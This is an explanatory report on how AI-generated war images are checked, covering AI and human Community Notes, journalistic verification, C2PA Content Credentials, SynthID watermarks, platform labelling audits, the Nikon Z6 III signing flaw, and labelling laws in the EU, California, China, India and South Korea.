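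Studies disagree on whether AI notes do better than human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, found that X showed 18 percent of AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9 percent of human ones. AI notes were also three times as likely to flag manipulated media, but did not get a verdict any faster. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of one AI writer, X showed 13 percent of its notes and 18 percent of the human ones. The AI writer submitted its notes later and so received fewer ratings, but raters judged 1.1 percent of them unhelpful, compared with 4.1 percent of the human notes. AI writers seem to be at least as accurate as the average volunteer, and their success depends heavily on submitting notes early.

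Indicator objects that a system meant to empower ordinary users now depends on very few people who run bots. Miller and colleagues reply that raters remain in charge. Of the posts with a published note, 42 percent had notes only from AI, which they interpret as a sign that people saw no need to write another. The figure could equally mean that no volunteer had noticed those posts.

Relying on one company's models is also a risk. Chrysidis and colleagues report that when Community Notes on images name an AI system, often as evidence, they name Grok more than any other. Grok could therefore help write a note, supply its evidence and answer readers who ask whether the note is right. Human raters are the safeguard, but after an event like the Minab bombing, many of them may have asked Grok too.

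Changing the publication rule would help less than writing notes sooner. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 additional notes. Raters judged them about as good as the notes that X published but the new rule didn't. However, notes that both rules published appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier under the new one, which is little compared with the roughly eleven hours before anyone writes a first note on an AI image.

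### Checking the event instead of the picture

A journalist who receives a picture of an attack usually asks where and when it was taken and who else saw the attack. These questions apply whether or not AI made the picture. Such checks helped to expose several false pictures of the Iran war, through reverse-image searches and the absence of other witnesses. Tuquero also suggests comparing shop or street signs in the picture with Google Maps.

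In the case of the Minab school, the method confirmed a real event. The EBU's member broadcasters together used satellite images to locate the school near two Revolutionary Guard buildings, which they identified by signs in Farsi. Eyewitness videos matched the area. Some people online had argued that few children would have been at school on a Saturday, an objection no detector could have answered, but the Belgian broadcaster VRT pointed out that Saturday is a school day in Iran.

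VRT also separated real from fake footage of Dubai. The video of a rocket destroying the Burj Khalifa was AI-made, but Iran had struck an airport terminal, and real videos showed smoke near the skyscraper. Someone who relied on a detector might have learned that the rocket video was fake without learning whether Dubai had been hit.

| Check | Question it answers | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
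| Looking closely | Does the picture look artificial? | Seconds | People often misjudge real pictures as well as fakes |
| Detector or chatbot | Does the picture resemble AI-made ones? | Seconds | Misses many circulated fakes, and false alarms outnumber catches |
| Community Notes | Do people who usually disagree find a correction helpful? | Often most of a day | Most proposed notes never appear |
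| Place, time and second sources | Did this happen, there and then? | Minutes to days | Needs skilled people and independent evidence |

The journalist's check fails when there is nothing to compare a claim with. In the first weeks of the Iran war, the internet restrictions and the delay on satellite images removed much of the evidence that would normally settle a claim. Second sources must also be independent. Storm-1516's operators pay foreign news sites to run their stories so that readers who look for confirmation will find it.

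Human checking is also slow and expensive, and forgers can produce clips faster than anyone can check them. Community Notes spreads the results of these checks more widely than a newspaper could. The R Street Institute found that AI note writers often cite Reuters, the BBC, the Associated Press and fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. X's own program rejects a draft note claiming that a picture is old unless the cited source contains exactly the same picture, so somebody must already have found and published the original.

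## Content Credentials, watermarks and labels

A detector estimates a picture's origin from its pixels. Provenance systems instead rely on a record made by the camera or AI tool that produced the picture, so no estimate is needed as long as the record survives.

Suppose a news agency's photographer takes a picture of an airport fire with a camera that supports Content Credentials, the leading system of signed records of a file's origin. Someone else asks ChatGPT for a picture of a much bigger fire at the same airport. Both files start with a record of their origin, but both will probably have lost it by the time they appear in a reader's feed.

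### How a file gets its record

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology companies, camera makers and news organisations. C2PA (2025) explains how the camera or AI tool builds a record:

1. It writes statements about the file. One compulsory statement lists what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited". In ChatGPT's file, this is where the record identifies the picture as AI output.
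2. It puts the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a number of fixed length. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different number. This hash is the other compulsory statement, and it ties the record to that exact file.
3. It signs the statements with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
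4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's owner. Websites prove their identity to browsers in the same way. C2PA keeps a public list of the authorities it trusts.
5. It asks an outside service to confirm the date, because certificates expire and a checker needs to know that the signature is older than the expiry. A camera without an internet connection can get this time stamp later, while its certificate is still valid.

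The agency's editor then crops the photograph of the fire. If the editing program supports Content Credentials, it checks the camera's record, notes the result, and signs a new record that lists the original as the "parent" of the cropped version. A reader can check the hash of the cropped picture but not that of the original, because the original isn't in the file. For that, the reader has to trust the program's note. If the program doesn't support the standard, the cropped picture no longer matches the hash, and whoever signs it next implicitly vouches for the crop too.

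At the other end, an app or website recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate authority on the trusted list. If all three checks succeed, it can show a badge. On LinkedIn, for example, readers can click a "CR" badge to see whether AI was involved, which camera or program made the file and who issued the record, according to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*

A successful Content Credentials check shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its caption is true. A signed date could still expose an old video reposted as today's news, but only if the original camera signed the video, and almost no footage from before 2023 has such a record.

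### Watermarks and fingerprints

Anyone can delete a Content Credentials record without changing the picture, but a watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture. Google's system, SynthID, is the best documented. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that makes tiny changes to the pixels after the AI model has finished the image, and a decoder that later looks for the pattern. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

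Watermark designers have to trade off invisibility, robustness and the amount of information the mark carries. A stronger mark survives more compression and cropping but is easier to see, and a mark that carries more information, such as which model made the image, is harder to keep both invisible and robust. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, so they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. In tests, researchers have removed invisible watermarks almost completely with little visible damage to the image.

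A watermark decoder raises far fewer false alarms than a detector because it looks for a pattern that someone added deliberately. Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID at a setting that wrongly flagged one unmarked image in a thousand. At that setting, a decoder checking a million images, 10,000 of them marked, would wrongly flag about 990. If it found all the marked images, 91 percent of its flags would be correct, compared with 32 percent for the hypothetical detector in the previous section.

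But a decoder recognises only its own company's watermark. NewsGuard removed the watermarks (presumably the visible ones) from five images made with Google's generator, and Google's chatbot Gemini still recognised all five, but it did badly on videos from OpenAI's Sora. In August 2026, Indicator looked for AI companies' own checking tools, found them for only six of thirteen companies, and fooled all but one of the tools.

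A fingerprint is a short code that the company computes from a simplified version of the picture and stores in a database, without adding anything to the file. Similar pictures get similar codes, so a compressed copy can still be matched to the original. But different pictures sometimes get the same code, so a person should check important matches.

C2PA's standard lets companies use both methods to recover a lost record. A reference number in the watermark or a fingerprint match leads to a copy of the record on a server. The ChatGPT picture could still be traceable even if it lost its record on the way to a reader.

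### When the combined methods give a firm answer

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), examines how much a checker can conclude from a picture's record, watermark and fingerprint together. It considers pictures that an AI service makes and signs on its own well-protected servers. Each of the three checks can pass or fail in several ways, and the researchers listed 60 combinations of results that errors or attacks could produce.

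Only 20 of the 60 combinations gave what the researchers call high confidence. In all 20, either the attached record passes its checks or the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash exactly matches the file. A fingerprint alone is never enough. These figures don't measure how often the checks succeed, and the researchers expect most files to fail every check until more companies adopt the standard.

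The need for an exact match is a serious limitation on social media because platforms usually compress pictures, which changes the hash. The watermark in the ChatGPT picture may well survive compression and lead to OpenAI's record, but the compressed copy would no longer qualify for high confidence by Microsoft's standard. A platform could solve this by checking the record on upload and signing its own compressed copy. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore something similar.

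Microsoft helped found C2PA, so its criticisms of Content Credentials are more persuasive than its advice to rely on them. The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow its own recommendations.

### Accurate records that mislead

Young and colleagues also describe "reversal attacks", which make a genuine picture look artificial or an artificial one look genuine. For example, someone could use an AI tool to change one unimportant detail in the agency's photograph of the airport fire. The tool would correctly record that AI had modified the picture, but if a platform showed only an "AI" label, readers might conclude that there had been no fire.

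Something like this happened by accident during the Iran war, when an apparently AI-sharpened photograph of an American pilot in Kuwait carried Google's watermark, although the encounter it showed was real. Young and colleagues propose marking the edited area and showing a small copy of the original beside the picture. This would help readers who click on the label, but most people scrolling through a feed probably won't.

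IPTC, the standards body for news agencies and publishers, has long maintained a set of descriptive tags for photographs, including one for AI-generated content. The tags are unsigned, so anyone with suitable software can add or change them. IPTC recommends that AI companies include both its tag and a signed record in their files, so that more platforms notice at least one of them. Young and colleagues warn against showing readers any unsigned information. The tag helps platforms label AI pictures whose makers are honest, but a platform that trusts it could also label a genuine photograph as AI because someone added the tag to discredit it.

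### What happened when journalists uploaded AI pictures

In an October 2025 test for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post journalists made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to click to see, and its wording, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI.

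Over three weeks, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. The only videos TikTok labelled were those made with its own AI tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's analysis explains most of the remaining gaps.

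| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Meta's output, because it read Content Credentials but not the IPTC tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | Google's output, because it could not read Google's more complex record |
| YouTube | About 50% | Meta's output, among others |
| TikTok | About 33% | Meta's output, among others |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | OpenAI's and Google's output, because it read the IPTC tag but apparently not Content Credentials |

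Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, but its generator wrote the unsigned tag instead of Content Credentials. OpenAI and Google both used Content Credentials, but in different versions. Engineers could fix these ordinary compatibility problems fairly quickly if their companies wanted to. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it".

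The scores of 67 percent depend on which pictures were tested. LinkedIn recognised output from two of the three companies, so its score would have been higher without Meta's pictures and lower with more of them. Indicator also used tools from companies that had promised to mark their output. Platforms would presumably label almost no pictures from a model that adds no mark, such as one running on a forger's own computer. In everyday use, these platforms therefore probably label a smaller share of AI-generated pictures than they did in the audit.

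### Where X stands

X, formerly Twitter, belonged to C2PA until Elon Musk bought the company. It was among the platforms that removed the Content Credentials from The Washington Post's video and showed no warning. Neither of Indicator's audits covered X.

X checks some metadata, since its March 2026 rule against undisclosed AI war videos relies partly on signals that AI tools leave in files. But it can read a video's record at upload and still publish a copy without the record. This seems to be common. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms use the records internally without displaying them to users. Such a platform can detect that the picture of the airport fire came from ChatGPT without telling its readers.

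### What a missing record proves

A valid signature from a news organisation is good evidence that a clip came from that organisation. A missing signature is hardly evidence of anything while so few genuine clips reach readers with one. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

Suppose that a feed contains ten genuine clips with a broadcaster's logo for every forged one, and that forgeries never have a valid record. If a share s of the genuine clips reach readers with their record intact, there are 10 × (1 − s) genuine clips without a record for every forgery.

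| Genuine clips with a record (s) | Chance that a clip without one is forged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 95% | 67% |

The value of s depends on both outlets and platforms. If a broadcaster signs everything but a platform strips every record, s is zero on that platform. Even when s is 95 percent, a third of the clips without a record are genuine. Many of these would come from small outlets, or from witnesses whose phones can't sign pictures. If readers learned to treat every unsigned picture as suspect, people in poorer countries and war zones would lose the most, and a government that wanted to deny an atrocity would have another excuse.

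### Signing against a forged news clip

The forgers behind the fake Euronews report about the Swiss bar fire took Euronews's footage, added other pictures and replaced the narration. If Euronews had signed the original, those changes would have invalidated the signature. But the forgers could have exported the clip without a signed record, and it would have looked like nearly every other clip on Telegram or X.

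Forgers can also sign a clip themselves to give it a valid record. They can't sign as Euronews without its private key, but a certificate under a similar name might fool a careless reader, as a lookalike domain does. They can also paste a picture of the "CR" badge into the corner of a video, where it looks official but does nothing when clicked.

Signing is more helpful to people who already suspect a forgery. A signed and dated original would let Euronews's fact-checkers show in seconds which version came first. If the broadcaster also put an invisible watermark in its footage, the watermark might survive in the forged version, and software could use it to direct viewers to the real report. This would help with Matryoshka's clips, which often reuse genuine footage, but not with Storm-1516's videos of staged witnesses, which have no original.

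Platforms could do more with signatures than readers can. C2PA suggests that a platform could use the record to confirm that a news video came from the account that posted it. A platform could go further and recognise the logos of broadcasters that sign all their clips, then hold back any clip that has the logo but no signature. This check would also hold back satire, commentary and clips people filmed from their televisions, so human reviewers would have to review each held clip. It would work only on platforms that chose to use it, and no platform in the audits even labelled all the AI content that the journalists posted.

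### Trials by news organisations

Many of the news industry's early trials cover the path of a picture from photographer to newsroom. The news agency AFP used a prototype Nikon camera to test signed photographs during the 2024 US elections, according to Nikon Rumors, a site for camera enthusiasts. In May 2026 Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that issues certificates, adds time stamps and checks the history of pictures from two of its professional cameras.

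Signing probably works best at present when photographers send files directly to a photo agency, because the agency can insist on signed files and no social media platform strips the records on the way. Der Spiegel's problem with AI images from Iran arose at this stage, when the pictures passed through several agencies without labels. An agency that required a camera's record for news photographs would at least have noticed that these had none, but it would also have had to turn away genuine pictures from photographers with older cameras.

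Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, published in October 2026, describes the British government's trial of the technology on some of its own material. The credentials could help people check an official announcement, as long as they see it somewhere that displays them.

### The camera that signed a flying pug

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode and used it to make his Z6 III sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signature was valid, and the record identified the picture as one taken with the camera.

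Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and withdrew every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why that wasn't enough. The standard lets software check whether an issuer has withdrawn a certificate, but the available tools didn't do this by default, so the pug image still passed. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing images until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default.

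Honest photographers were also affected when Nikon told its customers that the signed records on pictures they had already taken "cannot be used as proof of provenance". A newspaper that had relied on those records would have had to go back to asking the photographer where a picture came from.

C2PA's conformance programme, launched in 2025, assesses products, and each certificate records how well the device protects its key. Young and colleagues think this protection matters most for devices that work offline, because their owners control the software and could make it sign false statements. They conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't give high-confidence results unless it has a secure chip. This is a problem for war reporting. When the government restricted the internet during the Iran war, the people with the most important pictures often couldn't get online.

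Records can also endanger the people whose work they describe. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, describes a scenario from the human rights group Witness in which a filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that supports Content Credentials. She later wants to send damaging footage to journalists anonymously, but its record might reveal her identity. C2PA's core standard doesn't require a person's identity, and it lets people remove sensitive details from a record, but she would have to know that those details were there.

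### What the labelling laws require

Companies adopted most of these measures voluntarily. By December 2026 several governments required some form of labelling, but their laws differ in whether they apply to the companies that make AI tools, the platforms that distribute the results, or both.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Duties of AI companies | Duties of platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
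| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies from 2 August 2026, with a later date for some systems | Mark output so that software can recognise it | No direct duty to label |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI companies from August 2026, platforms from January 2027 | Hide a record in the file, offer a visible label, provide a public checking tool | Keep records and show them to users |
| China's labelling measures | In force since 1 September 2025 | Add visible and hidden labels | Check uploads and label them |
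| India's amended IT rules | In force since 20 February 2026 | Label output and embed lasting metadata | Ask uploaders about AI use, check their answers, label posts, remove unlawful ones quickly |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Tell users that AI made the output | No direct duty to label |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers two groups, according to *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (Daws, 2026). Providers, which supply AI systems, must make their output recognisable to software as AI-generated, as far as technically feasible. Deployers, which use AI systems professionally, must tell people when realistic pictures, sound or video are artificial. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) gives 2 August as the starting date. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever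 is higher.

Some reports gave a different date. On 2 December, BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* said the marking duties took effect that day. The December date probably applies to AI systems that were already on sale in August, since the European Commission had proposed in 2025 to give these extra time. By then a voluntary code of practice for companies had also been published, as Punto Informatico's *AI Act* reported.

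The duties also cover text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text written by its chatbot, Claude. Masnick objected that such a mark does not distinguish people who use AI to deceive from people who use it because they are disabled or writing in a second language. The mark would also do little against invented news outlets, because CopyCop's operators run their own altered model and, as Young and colleagues note, paraphrasing can remove any text watermark.

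Article 50 places no direct duty on platforms, so a platform can strip the mark from a picture that the generator marked properly. The Digital Services Act, under which the Commission fined X, comes closer to imposing such a duty because it requires very large platforms to reduce the risks of deceptive AI content. The Commission's election guidance recommends provenance information as one way to do so.

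California's law deals more directly with the stripping of provenance data. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. If platforms comply, clips from outlets that sign their work will start to reach readers with that data attached. The law also forbids websites that host AI models from knowingly offering models that don't mark their output. This is one of the few rules that cover freely downloadable models, although it doesn't affect copies people already have. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must give buyers the option of adding provenance data to what they capture.

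Young and colleagues see two problems with the law. It calls for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, but beginners can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove invisible ones. And because it allows any widely adopted standard, platforms may display old, unsigned metadata that someone has altered. The second problem is more worrying because a platform would present a forger's false date as official information.

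China's measures go furthest in making platforms check uploads themselves. Platforms must look for a hidden label in each uploaded file and mark the post as AI-generated if they find one. If there is no hidden label, they mark the post as possibly AI-generated when the uploader says they used AI, and as suspected AI-generated when the platform only finds signs of it. These graded labels convey uncertainty better than a plain "AI" badge, but they depend on detectors that often misjudge social media pictures. Older Chinese rules also forbid anyone to delete or hide such labels.

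The first draft of India's rules, from October 2025, would have required a label covering 10 percent of a picture's surface. The final version dropped the fixed size but still requires large platforms to ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and to check the answer. It also cut the deadline for removing unlawful content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three.

If interest fades as quickly as it did for the Facebook posts in Goldstein and colleagues' study, a post removed three hours after publication will have received only about a fifth of the engagement it would otherwise get. But the three-hour deadline starts with the order. If someone takes a day to notice the post and obtain an order, the post will already have had 87 percent of that engagement when the platform removes it. The short deadline also makes platforms more likely to delete lawful posts to be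 safe, the risk that Truong and colleagues warned about.
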